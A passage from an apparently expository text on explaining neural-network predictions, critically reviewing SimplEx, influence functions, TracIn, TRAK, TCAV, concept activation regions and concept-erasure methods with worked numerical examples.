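Even with a fixed corpus, the weights may not be unique. If the corpus also includes a fourth patient, Dee, at (2, 0), halfway between Ann and Ben, then the new patient at (1, 2) can be described either as the earlier mixture of Ann, Ben and Cal or as exactly half Dee and half Cal. Both explanations are perfect by every measure SimplEx offers, but only the first includes Ann and Ben.

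Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no corpus member's representation is a combination of the others (with coefficients that sum to one and may be negative). Such a corpus can have at most one more member than the latent representation has entries. The representations in both of their main models had 50 entries, so the proof doesn't cover their corpora of 100 and 1,000 members. They call SimplEx robust because its fit varied little between runs, but the fit could be this stable even if each run gave a different list of patients.

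### What ten clinicians thought

Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians one explanation of a model's prediction that a patient, Joe, would die of prostate cancer. SimplEx represented Joe as a mixture of 66% Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% Max, who had survived. It also gave a score for each of Bill's and Max's features. The clinicians then rated five statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
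|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the corpus patients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had survived, this would cast doubt on Joe's prediction | 6 | 1 | 3 |

These are opinions about one case, and the study did not test whether SimplEx helped anyone predict the model's output or catch an error. The free choice of corpus, one of the method's main advertised advantages, had more opponents than supporters. Crabbé and colleagues respond that this freedom does no harm, since clinicians who don't want it can use a random sample of the training data. That response is too generous to the method, because the British and American doctors would reach opposite conclusions.

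Clinicians agreed most about wanting to know which features make two patients alike, but this was not an endorsement of SimplEx's particular way of identifying those features.

### Alike in what respect?

As with the three red balls, neighbours show that the model treats two cases as similar, but not in what respect. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known image classifier had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had linked the error to skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players. Many also had a ball in the air, white clothing and arms in a similar position. Any or all of these features could have made the images similar to the photograph.

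Papernot and McDaniel then cropped the ball out, and the prediction changed to "racket". The new neighbours were white tennis players, mostly dressed in white, on green lawns. The experiment suggests that the ball affected the prediction, although cropping also changed the framing. The evidence comes from altering the photograph and seeing the prediction change, while the original neighbours only helped identify what to alter.

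Close neighbours can also make an error look reasonable. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. When a model misreads a digit, the ordinary nearest-neighbour method shows the images closest to it. The paper's method instead picks examples that better represent the predicted class, so that a user who can't read Kannada notices the mismatch. This helps users spot mistakes, but they no longer see which cases the model treats as most similar.

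Another response is to explain the neighbours by their features. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) recommends this for high-dimensional data, where the neighbours themselves may be too complex to interpret. The integrated Jacobian also does this. The approach works reasonably well for patient records, because a feature such as "PSA" has a meaning outside the model.

The answer is much weaker for pixels. In one test, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in 500 corpus images of digits and measured how much the residual grew. It grew more than when they chose pixels with Integrated Gradients, at least when they blacked out only a few. So the high-scoring pixels do matter for the reconstruction. But the comparison favored these scores slightly, because Integrated Gradients scores pixels by their effect on the output, while the test measured the latent representation.

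But the result is still a saliency map, drawn over the corpus image instead of the new one. Like other saliency maps, it shows which parts of the image matter but not what about them matters. The scores are Integrated Gradients applied to a different output, the position along the line towards the new case, so they also have the weakness that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for Integrated Gradients. A positive score for a feature does not imply that increasing the feature would bring the two cases closer together.

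*NObSP* (2026) compares cases by their vectors of contributions to the predicted class, so the neighbours are cases whose predictions the model formed in a similar way. Ordinary latent distance includes differences that don't affect the prediction, such as the one between Ben and the patient at (5, −2). Leaving these differences out should make the neighbours more relevant to the prediction, but the reader still has to work out what the neighbours have in common.

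In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) measure how much a concept makes two images alike. Each concept is a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a latent representation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. They subtract the concept from one image's representation and measure how far the similarity falls, then do the same for the other image and add the two results.

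They tested this on collages of four small pictures, where they knew what each pair had in common. Removing shared concepts from one collage lowered the cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs, depending on how much the collages differed. In another test, a linear regression predicted the similarity of two images from the concept scores with an R² above 0.87.

This explains a similarity score, not a prediction, because two images may share a concept that a classifier never uses. The concepts also have no names, so Roberts and colleagues show each one by example, using the image crops that activate it most. If all the crops show striped sleeves, the reader has to guess whether the concept is stripes or sleeves.

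## Did the similar training example cause the prediction?

SimplEx can compare a new case with cases that were never in the training data, and those cannot have caused the prediction. Even if the nearest neighbour was in the training data, its closeness in latent space only describes the finished model and doesn't show whether training on that example caused the prediction. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, train the model again and measure how much the prediction changes, which is the example's influence.

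Suppose a model's training data consist of three cases with the values 1, 2 and 9, and the model predicts their mean, 4, for every new case. A new case has a true value of 2.1. The most similar known case is 2, but removing 9 changes the prediction far more. (The last column comes from a shortcut explained below.)

| Case removed | New prediction | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
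| 1 | 5.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | +1 | +0.67 |
| 9 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1.67 |

Influence also has a sign. The prediction of 4 is too high for the new case, and removing 9 makes it more accurate, so 9 is a harmful example. The other two examples are helpful, and 1 is more helpful than 2, even though 2 is much closer to 2.1.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Measuring influence this way for 50,000 training examples takes 50,000 extra training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided this with a technique from the statistics of the 1970s and 80s. They give an example slightly more or less weight, calculate how the best parameters respond, and extrapolate to removing it altogether. The derivation has five steps:

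1. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss R(θ), in which each of the n examples has weight 1/n. Give example z an extra weight ε, so that the new parameters θ_ε minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Setting ε = −1/n removes z.
2. The slope is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
3. Write Δ for the change θ_ε − θ̂ and approximate both slopes near θ̂ by straight lines. This gives ∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R and describes how sharply the training loss curves.
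4. ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ is a minimum. Solving for Δ and dropping terms in ε² gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Set ε = −1/n and multiply by the rate at which the loss on a query q changes with the parameters:

change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

In the example with three cases, let the loss be half the squared difference between the prediction and a case's value. The slope for 9 is then 4 − 9 = −5 and H is 1, so the estimated change in the prediction is −5/3, or about −1.67, but the true change is −2.5. The estimate is off because step 4 drops the term ε∇²L. That term is −1/3 here, since removing one of three cases removes a third of the curvature. Keeping it gives the true change, (−5/3)/(2/3) = −2.5. With 1,000 cases, dropping the term would make the estimate off by only 0.1%.

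The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it. They approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient once, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

The formula differs from a similarity measure in two ways. Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients and therefore more influence. H⁻¹ also gives an example more influence if the parameter change from removing it would increase the loss on few other examples.

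### Representer points, TracIn and TRAK

Other methods divide the credit for a prediction differently. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a representer theorem for networks whose last layer is linear. If training includes a penalty λ on the squared size of that layer's weights and stops exactly where the slope is zero, then those weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' latent representations. The score of a query x for a class is therefore

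score = Σᵢ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × ∂L/∂(score of xᵢ)

A training example contributes a lot if its latent representation resembles the query's and its loss still has a large gradient with respect to its score. The contribution can be positive, which supports the class, or negative, which opposes it. In one case, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that most opposed "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals and were labelled as the other animal.

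*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes this method as numerically more stable than influence functions but limited to the final layer. The method treats the latent representations as fixed, so it does not count a training example's effect on them. The sum describes the model already trained, so deleting an example's term does not show what retraining without that example would produce.

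TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run itself. Each time training uses example z, the parameters move and the loss on the query changes, and TracIn adds up the reductions. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, this keeps the training set fixed, where earlier methods consider a changed one. The practical version uses k saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, with parameters wₜ and step size ηₜ:

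TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(wₜ, z)·∇L(wₜ, q)

Garima and colleagues consider removal a poor test when the data contain near copies. If a network learned to recognise a rare breed from two nearly identical photographs, removing either one changes little because the other remains. TracIn assigns influence to both, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that its estimates may be less accurate when it uses only a few checkpoints.

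TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. The problem then becomes logistic regression, for which good influence estimates already exist, with gradients as the inputs. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output for x, compressed by a random projection, let G be the matrix of these gradients for all training examples, and let pᵢ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example zᵢ. For one network,

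score of zᵢ = g(q)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)

The last factor shrinks the scores of examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. TRAK averages the parts of this formula over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

### How accurate are the estimates for deep networks?

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum, and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang added a damping term to the Hessian to make it invertible. For a small network with 2,616 parameters, their estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining.

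Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks. For a given test image, they took the 40 training examples with the highest estimated influence, removed each in turn, and continued training from the already trained parameters. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.95 in a small network and 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both photographs they tried.

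In a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. However, weight decay does not reliably raise the correlation. For the CIFAR-10 test image with the highest loss, three of the five networks in Basu and colleagues' results had higher correlations without weight decay.

The ImageNet result may partly reflect a poor method of checking the estimates. When the researchers continued training with all the images, the loss on one of the two test photographs fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also considered the reason for the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures used to validate the estimates.

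In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that the estimates accurately measure something other than the effect of retraining. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, and retraining a half-trained network also changes it by training it for longer. Damping keeps the estimate close to the old parameters. In their experiments, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch between the estimates and retraining. For most networks, the errors from straight-line approximation and inexact Hessian calculations were at least ten times smaller.

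The question they have in mind starts from the trained network. How would it change if one raised its loss on example z, while penalising any change in its other predictions and its parameters? They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For networks trained on handwritten digits, they removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change:

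| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals per network, differences among the low figures mean little, but the last column is clearly better. This is less surprising than it looks because the influence estimate is constructed as a straight-line approximation to the PBRF. The result shows that the approximation is good, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is what people want to know. Someone who asks whether a network would have given the same answer if it had never seen a certain photograph is asking about retraining the network without it.

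Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on exact retraining. Later researchers have largely accepted the distinction. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a major methodological lesson: separate the quantity one wants from the approximation used to estimate it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for whole groups of examples against the PBRF instead of retraining, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also targets the PBRF for language models.

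Park and colleagues also judged scores by retraining, but they removed half the data at a time, which has a much larger effect than removing one example. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves. They predicted a model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its half, then computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, a method that fits its scores to thousands of retrained models, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Influence functions did significantly worse. Similarity between latent representations could not meaningfully predict the effects of changing the training set either, so a list of nearest neighbours is poor evidence about what caused a prediction. The test is less informative about single examples, since errors in individual scores can cancel in a sum over half the data.

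### The same data can produce different models

Training a network twice on the same data can produce two networks that make different predictions, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Park and colleagues note that the training data can't explain these differences, and they average over several networks to reduce the noise. *f-INE* (2025) found that the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK were all inconsistent when only the order of the data changed. It proposes defining influence as a statistical test of whether many runs with a training example give different results from many runs without it.

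*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also aims to predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Suppose that without a photograph every run gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, and that with it half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average is the same, so a score based on averages would be zero, even though the photograph changes the probability by 0.4 in every run. The paper also derives influence functions from this approach without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, which gives them a better theoretical basis for neural networks than the original derivation did.

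A distribution over training runs describes what a training procedure tends to produce. The PBRF starts from one particular network, such as the one that made a patient's prediction. The choice between them depends on whether someone wants to know about the procedure or the model in use.

### Sensible examples and influential ones

The gradient measure that did best in the tests of Hanawa and colleagues compares only the directions of two gradients. Measures that also use their lengths, influence functions among them, did much worse:

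| Measure | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Relative influence (ignores length) | 78% | 66% |
| Cosine of gradients (ignores length) | Over 99% | 75% |

For comparison, a random choice among C equally common classes is correct with probability 1/C (*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, 2024), which is 10% for ten classes.

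Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a few training examples with extremely large gradients, which influence functions kept selecting whatever the query was. The 9 in the earlier example also ranks first every time, but correctly, because it has the largest influence on every prediction the model makes. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that outliers can also receive more credit than they deserve.

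The two class tests check whether an explanation is plausible, so a low score in them does not show that a measure gets influence wrong. Hanawa and colleagues advise against influence functions only for explanations by similar cases. They fear that people who see a dog offered as the reason for "cat" will conclude that the model makes errors and start to ignore it, even when its prediction is right.

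Koh and Liang found that, in a network that distinguishes dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were photographs of dogs. The latent representations of these photographs were very different from the fish's. The photographs may have helped set the boundary between the two classes, but a viewer can't tell that by looking at them. Even if the estimate of their influence is right, it doesn't show how they affected the prediction.

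An influential example explains more when the reader can see how it relates to the query. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang then estimated how changing each feature of a training example would affect the query, and the feature "child" stood out. The problem was not apparent from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than "child". The researchers had planted the fault, so they knew what to look for. As with SimplEx's feature scores, the calculation helped because the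 feature has a meaning for readers, unlike a pixel.

Finding mislabelled data doesn't require such a connection, because a person can check the label of each suspicious example. The usual method ranks examples by self-influence, an estimate of how much removing an example would change the model's loss on that example. Koh and Liang changed 10% of the labels in a set of emails and found the errors faster this way than by checking the emails with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, Garima and colleagues found over 80% of the errors in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with under 50% for influence functions and representer points. They computed the influence functions for the last layer only, because the full Hessian took too much computation. But self-influence involves no query, so finding errors this way is only weak evidence that the same scores can explain a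 prediction. Self-influence also can't distinguish errors from unusual cases, so the 9 would top the ranking whether it was a typing mistake for 0.9 or a correct measurement.

The cosine of gradients is better than raw influence for finding a doctor a precedent for a prediction, as long as nobody presents the precedent as the cause. A patient who wants to know whether a particular record changed his result needs evidence that is harder to get, from comparing many models trained with the record to many trained without it. If the record is one of thousands, its effect may well be too small to distinguish from the randomness of training.

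## How can one test whether a model uses a concept that people have named?

An influential training example doesn't show which of its properties influenced the model. An analyst who suspects that the model uses a particular property, such as stripes, can test for that. The best-known test is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the caption experiment. It checks whether a class score would rise if the latent representation of an image became slightly more "striped".

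### From pictures of stripes to a score

The analyst defines the concept by collecting pictures, with striped objects as positive examples and random photographs as negative ones. The pictures don't have to come from the training data, and for one test Kim and colleagues used only 30 per concept from a search engine. The rest is calculation:

1. Run both sets of pictures through the model up to a chosen layer and record their latent representations.
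2. Train a linear probe, a small classifier with a flat boundary, to separate the two sets.
3. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary that points to the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
4. For a photograph x of a zebra, compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the latent representation, and take its dot product with the CAV: sensitivity = ∇h(φ(x))·v.
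5. Do this for every zebra photograph. The TCAV score is the share of them with a positive sensitivity.

In a two-dimensional latent space, let the CAV be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph be (−1, 2). The sensitivity is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.0, so a step of 0.01 in the striped direction raises the zebra score by about 0.01. A photograph with the gradient (2, −2) has a sensitivity of −0.4. If three of four photographs have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is 0.75. The TCAV score counts only signs, so it can reach 1 even if stripes barely affect the zebra score for any photograph.

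Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a CAV. A linear probe can usually separate two random sets of pictures when the latent representation has more entries than there are examples. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, with different random negatives, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. At one layer, this check removed a spurious high score for "dotted" in zebras.

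The check is easy to pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is statistically significant. The retraining also varies only the negative examples, so it can't reveal poorly chosen positive examples.

A probe trained to separate striped objects from random photographs may learn to detect any regular texture rather than stripes. Relative CAVs reduce this problem by replacing the random photographs with negative examples from related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures.

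Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs to test two widely used image classifiers and found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. "Female" was highly relevant to aprons, although the networks had never been trained on gender labels. They also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At grade 1, the TCAV score was relatively high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like the model to give these aneurysms less weight. The aneurysms are a plausible cause of the error, but confirming this would take another experiment, such as removing them from the images and running the model again.

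### When no straight line separates the concept

A CAV exists only if a flat boundary can at least roughly separate the positive examples from the negative ones. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that there is no reason to expect such a boundary, because a classifier is trained to separate its classes and the concept labels are not used in training.

They illustrate the point with four animals, to which one can give coordinates in a latent space with two entries:

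| | First entry −1 | First entry +1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Second entry +1** | Cow | Tiger (striped) |
| **Second entry −1** | Zebra (striped) | Lion |

A straight line can separate any one of the animals from the other three. For example, only the tiger's entries add up to more than 1. But no line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones. Such a line would need weights a and b and a constant c that make ax + by + c positive for the tiger and the zebra and negative for the lion and the cow. The tiger's value, a + b + c, and the zebra's, −a − b + c, add up to 2c, so c would have to be positive. The lion's and the cow's values also add up to 2c, so c would also have to be negative.

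The best linear probe classifies three of the four animals correctly, and several lines do equally well, so the CAV depends on which examples happen to be in the sample. TCAV would probably find no consistent effect of stripes here, even though the model clearly distinguishes striped from plain animals.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. For any point z in latent space they define a concept density, which is high near positive examples and low near negative ones:

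density(z) = average of k(z, positive example) − average of k(z, negative example)

The function k measures how close two points are, and a common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−γ²‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. With γ = 1, the tiger's closeness is 1 to itself, 0.0003 to the zebra and 0.018 to both the lion and the cow. Its density is therefore about 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. The zebra has the same density, and the lion and the cow have −0.48. The density is positive in the upper right and lower left quarters of the plane, so "striped" occupies two separate patches.

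Computing the density requires comparing against every example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier, which draws a similar curved boundary using only some of the examples. The concept activation region is the side of the boundary where the concept is mostly present. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its images whose latent representations lie in that region.

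Classifiers with curved boundaries were trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept and compared with linear probes on new images. The concepts were simple shapes in handwritten digits, such as loops, and 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour. The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate, especially in the later layers. This is good evidence that linear probes miss concepts that a network encodes.

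### Agreement with human labels

The next experiment is harder to interpret. Crabbé and van der Schaar used human labels to compute the share of each class that shows each concept, such as the share of a species that has yellow wings. They correlated these shares with the TCAR and TCAV scores. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. The gap was similar for heartbeat traces. They note that TCAV linked American crows to yellow wings and failed to link the digit 2 to curvature.

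These figures don't show that TCAR is better at finding what a model uses, because TCAR doesn't use the prediction head. Replacing the head with one that outputs "cow" for every image would leave all the TCAR scores unchanged. The human labels would reach a correlation of 1.00 in this test without any model.

TCAV measures whether more of a concept would raise the class's score or probability, which can differ from how often the class shows the concept. A handwritten 2 is curved, but the next most likely class may be 3, which is also curved, so more curvature need not make "2" more probable. In a two-class model with a linear head, TCAV cannot match the human shares at the last hidden layer, because the gradient there points in the same direction for every input. Each CAV therefore gives a score of 0 or 1, unless its sensitivity is exactly zero.

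TCAV may be wrong about the crows, since its linear probes were less accurate. But a low correlation with the labels doesn't prove that it is wrong, and even a high correlation wouldn't prove that the model uses the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the models learned the concepts as intended, which is fair if "learned" means only that the concepts can be detected in the latent representations.

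Their medical example has the same limit. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and tested whether it had learned the five grades that doctors use to describe how likely the cancer is to spread. Classifiers recovered the grade from the latent representation with 90% to 100% accuracy, although it was not an input. But doctors calculate the grade from two Gleason scores, which were both inputs, so the result may show little more than that the network retained those scores.

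In an appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a measure that does involve the prediction head. It replaces the CAV with the gradient of the concept density at the image's position, so the striped direction can vary from place to place. An image halfway between the lion and the tiger becomes more striped by moving up, while one halfway between the cow and the zebra becomes more striped by moving down. Multiplying this local direction by the gradient of the class probability gives a sensitivity, as in TCAV. This measure is more relevant to finding out what the model uses, but the correlations above are for TCAR.

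### One concept, two directions

Both methods depend on the probe dataset, the labelled pictures that define the concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this choice matters for a model that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts twice, using labelled photographs from ADE20k and then from Pascal, and measured the cosine similarity between the two CAVs for each concept. They also measured how well each probe worked by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a picture with the concept above one without it. Five randomly chosen concepts and the averages were:

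| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs | AUC with Pascal | AUC with ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 83% | 93% |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75% | 79% |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79% | 89% |
| Box | 0.086 | 80% | 83% |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93% | 97% |
| Average of all 32 | 0.087 | 88% | 92% |

(The paper's text gives the average similarity as 0.078 instead of 0.087.) Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0, so the two CAVs for the same concept were almost unrelated. Both sets of probes worked fairly well, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee a unique direction.

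The choice of direction can reverse the sign of the sensitivity. For the gradient (−1, 2), the CAV (0.6, 0.8) gave a sensitivity of +1.0, but the perpendicular CAV (0.8, −0.6) gives −2.0. The cosine figures compare vectors, not TCAV scores, so they don't show how often such reversals happen in practice.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the two datasets contain different mixes of pictures. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. A simpler method, which predicts the model's output from the human concept labels, was just as unstable. It explained the class "hockey arena" by concepts such as grandstand, goal and ice rink when it used ADE20k, but by plaything and road when it used Pascal. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, but few large datasets have concept labels.

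A CAV can also pick up things that often appear with the concept in the examples. When Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The CAV had apparently also picked up the executives' suits or ties.

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, calls concepts entangled when their CAVs overlap like this. He demonstrated entanglement with three versions of a set of synthetic images of coloured shapes, in which "red" and "triangle" were increasingly strongly associated. A positive sensitivity to "red" may then reflect the triangle instead of the colour. He advises comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any of them.

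He also found that a CAV depends on where the concept appears in the image and on which layer of the model is used. The latent representation of an image often has separate entries for each part of the image, so probe examples with stripes on the left produce a different CAV from those with stripes on the right.

The dependence on layers arises because many layers replace negative values with zero. Adding 1 to an entry of 3 before this step raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an entry of −2 leaves the result at zero. Adding the same vector in one layer can therefore change the next layer differently for different images, and in general no single vector in the later layer can reproduce all these changes. Nicolson shows that all three properties can affect TCAV scores, and recommends computing CAVs for several layers.

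### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the model detects these objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether this is plausible. They trained linear probes to detect concepts from the features of a standard image network, then compared how well the probes detected concepts with how well the scene model recognized its classes. They measured both by average precision, which rewards ranking the right pictures first, and adjusted it so that rare and common labels are comparable.

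The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. In a second comparison, the medians were 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that one method used to explain it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". If a model is worse at detecting bathtubs than bathrooms, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms mainly by their bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

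That rule is too strict, because several unreliable clues can add up to a reliable prediction. A network might detect toilets, tiles and taps poorly and still predict "bathroom" with near certainty when it finds weak signs of all three.

The 2.3% figure for birds also looks worse than it is, because it assumes that only 1 image in 200 shows the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar report an average accuracy of 93% for their bird concept classifiers, but half the images in their test sets showed the concept. If a classifier is right 93% of the time on images both with and without the concept, then among 200 images it has a 93% chance of flagging the one that shows the concept, but it will also flag about 14 others by mistake. Only about 6% of its detections would be correct. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they seem, although the comparison with the bird species, which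 uses the same rate of 1 in 200, still counts against many of the concepts.

### Erasing the concept

A positive sensitivity means only that a tiny step toward the concept raises the class score, not that the prediction depends on the concept. More stripes might raise the zebra score even if the model would still predict zebra without them. To test whether the prediction depends on the concept, one can erase the concept from the latent representation and run the prediction head again.

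*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests combinations of concepts by erasing them. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction when all others remain. Both sets must be minimal, with no superfluous concepts.

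Imagine a classifier that outputs "zebra" whenever it detects stripes together with a mane or hooves:

| Kind of explanation | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| Abductive (enough to keep "zebra") | {stripes, mane} and {stripes, hooves} |
| Contrastive (erasing them removes "zebra") | {stripes} and {mane, hooves} |

Erasing one concept at a time would show that the model uses the stripes but miss its use of the mane and the hooves, because the model can rely on either one without the other.

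Canizales and colleagues get concept directions from captions instead of labelled pictures. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared latent space, to turn captions that mention a concept into vectors, then average those vectors to get the concept's direction. A linear map translates between the classifier's latent space and CLIP's.

The simplest way to erase a concept with direction v from a representation z is to subtract the part of z that lies along v, which leaves z − (z·v)v. For z = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. However, this also changes the strength of any concept whose direction overlaps with v. Canizales and colleagues propose a method that finds the smallest change that removes one concept while preserving the others. In this example, preserving a second concept with direction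 (1, 0) gives (2, −1.5), which moves the representation by 2.5 instead of 2. If the cosine similarity between the two concepts were 0.99 instead of 0.6, and the dot product were still 2, the representation would have to move by about 14. Concepts with similar directions are therefore hard to erase separately without distorting the representation.

They applied this method and two existing ones to three image classifiers, using satellite images and photographs of animals and vehicles. For each group of images that a model had treated alike, such as cars it had classified correctly, they looked for explanations that many of the images shared. Single images often had hundreds of explanations, but in most groups ten or fewer were enough to cover every image. Explanations made up of one or two concepts generally applied to more images than longer ones.

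Some of the explanations exposed doubtful reasoning, such as relying on water to recognise ships. Others were bizarre. One of the five most widely shared explanations for "ship" in one model combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea, and "fairy" was among the top five for a type of farmland. The direction that CLIP assigns to "sausage" probably overlaps with something else in pictures of ships, since a classifier is unlikely to use sausages to recognise them. Even when erasure shows that a direction matters to the prediction, one still has to check that the direction's name is accurate.

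### What erasure takes for granted

All three erasure methods represent a concept by directions or linear relationships, so they have the same problem as in the example of the four animals. One of them, LEACE, makes the smallest change after which no linear probe can detect the concept. The striped animals and the plain ones both have an average position of (0, 0), so no linear probe can do better, by LEACE's criterion, than always giving the same answer. LEACE would therefore change nothing, and a curved boundary could still pick out the tiger and the zebra.

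Erasing a concept also requires a neutral replacement, just as hiding an image segment does. An abductive explanation may keep two concepts and erase nearly 300, which may produce a representation unlike that of any real photograph. The third method, SPLiCE, rebuilds each representation from a small number of concepts. With the VGG19 network, this rebuilding often changed the prediction before any concept was erased, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SPLiCE for that network.

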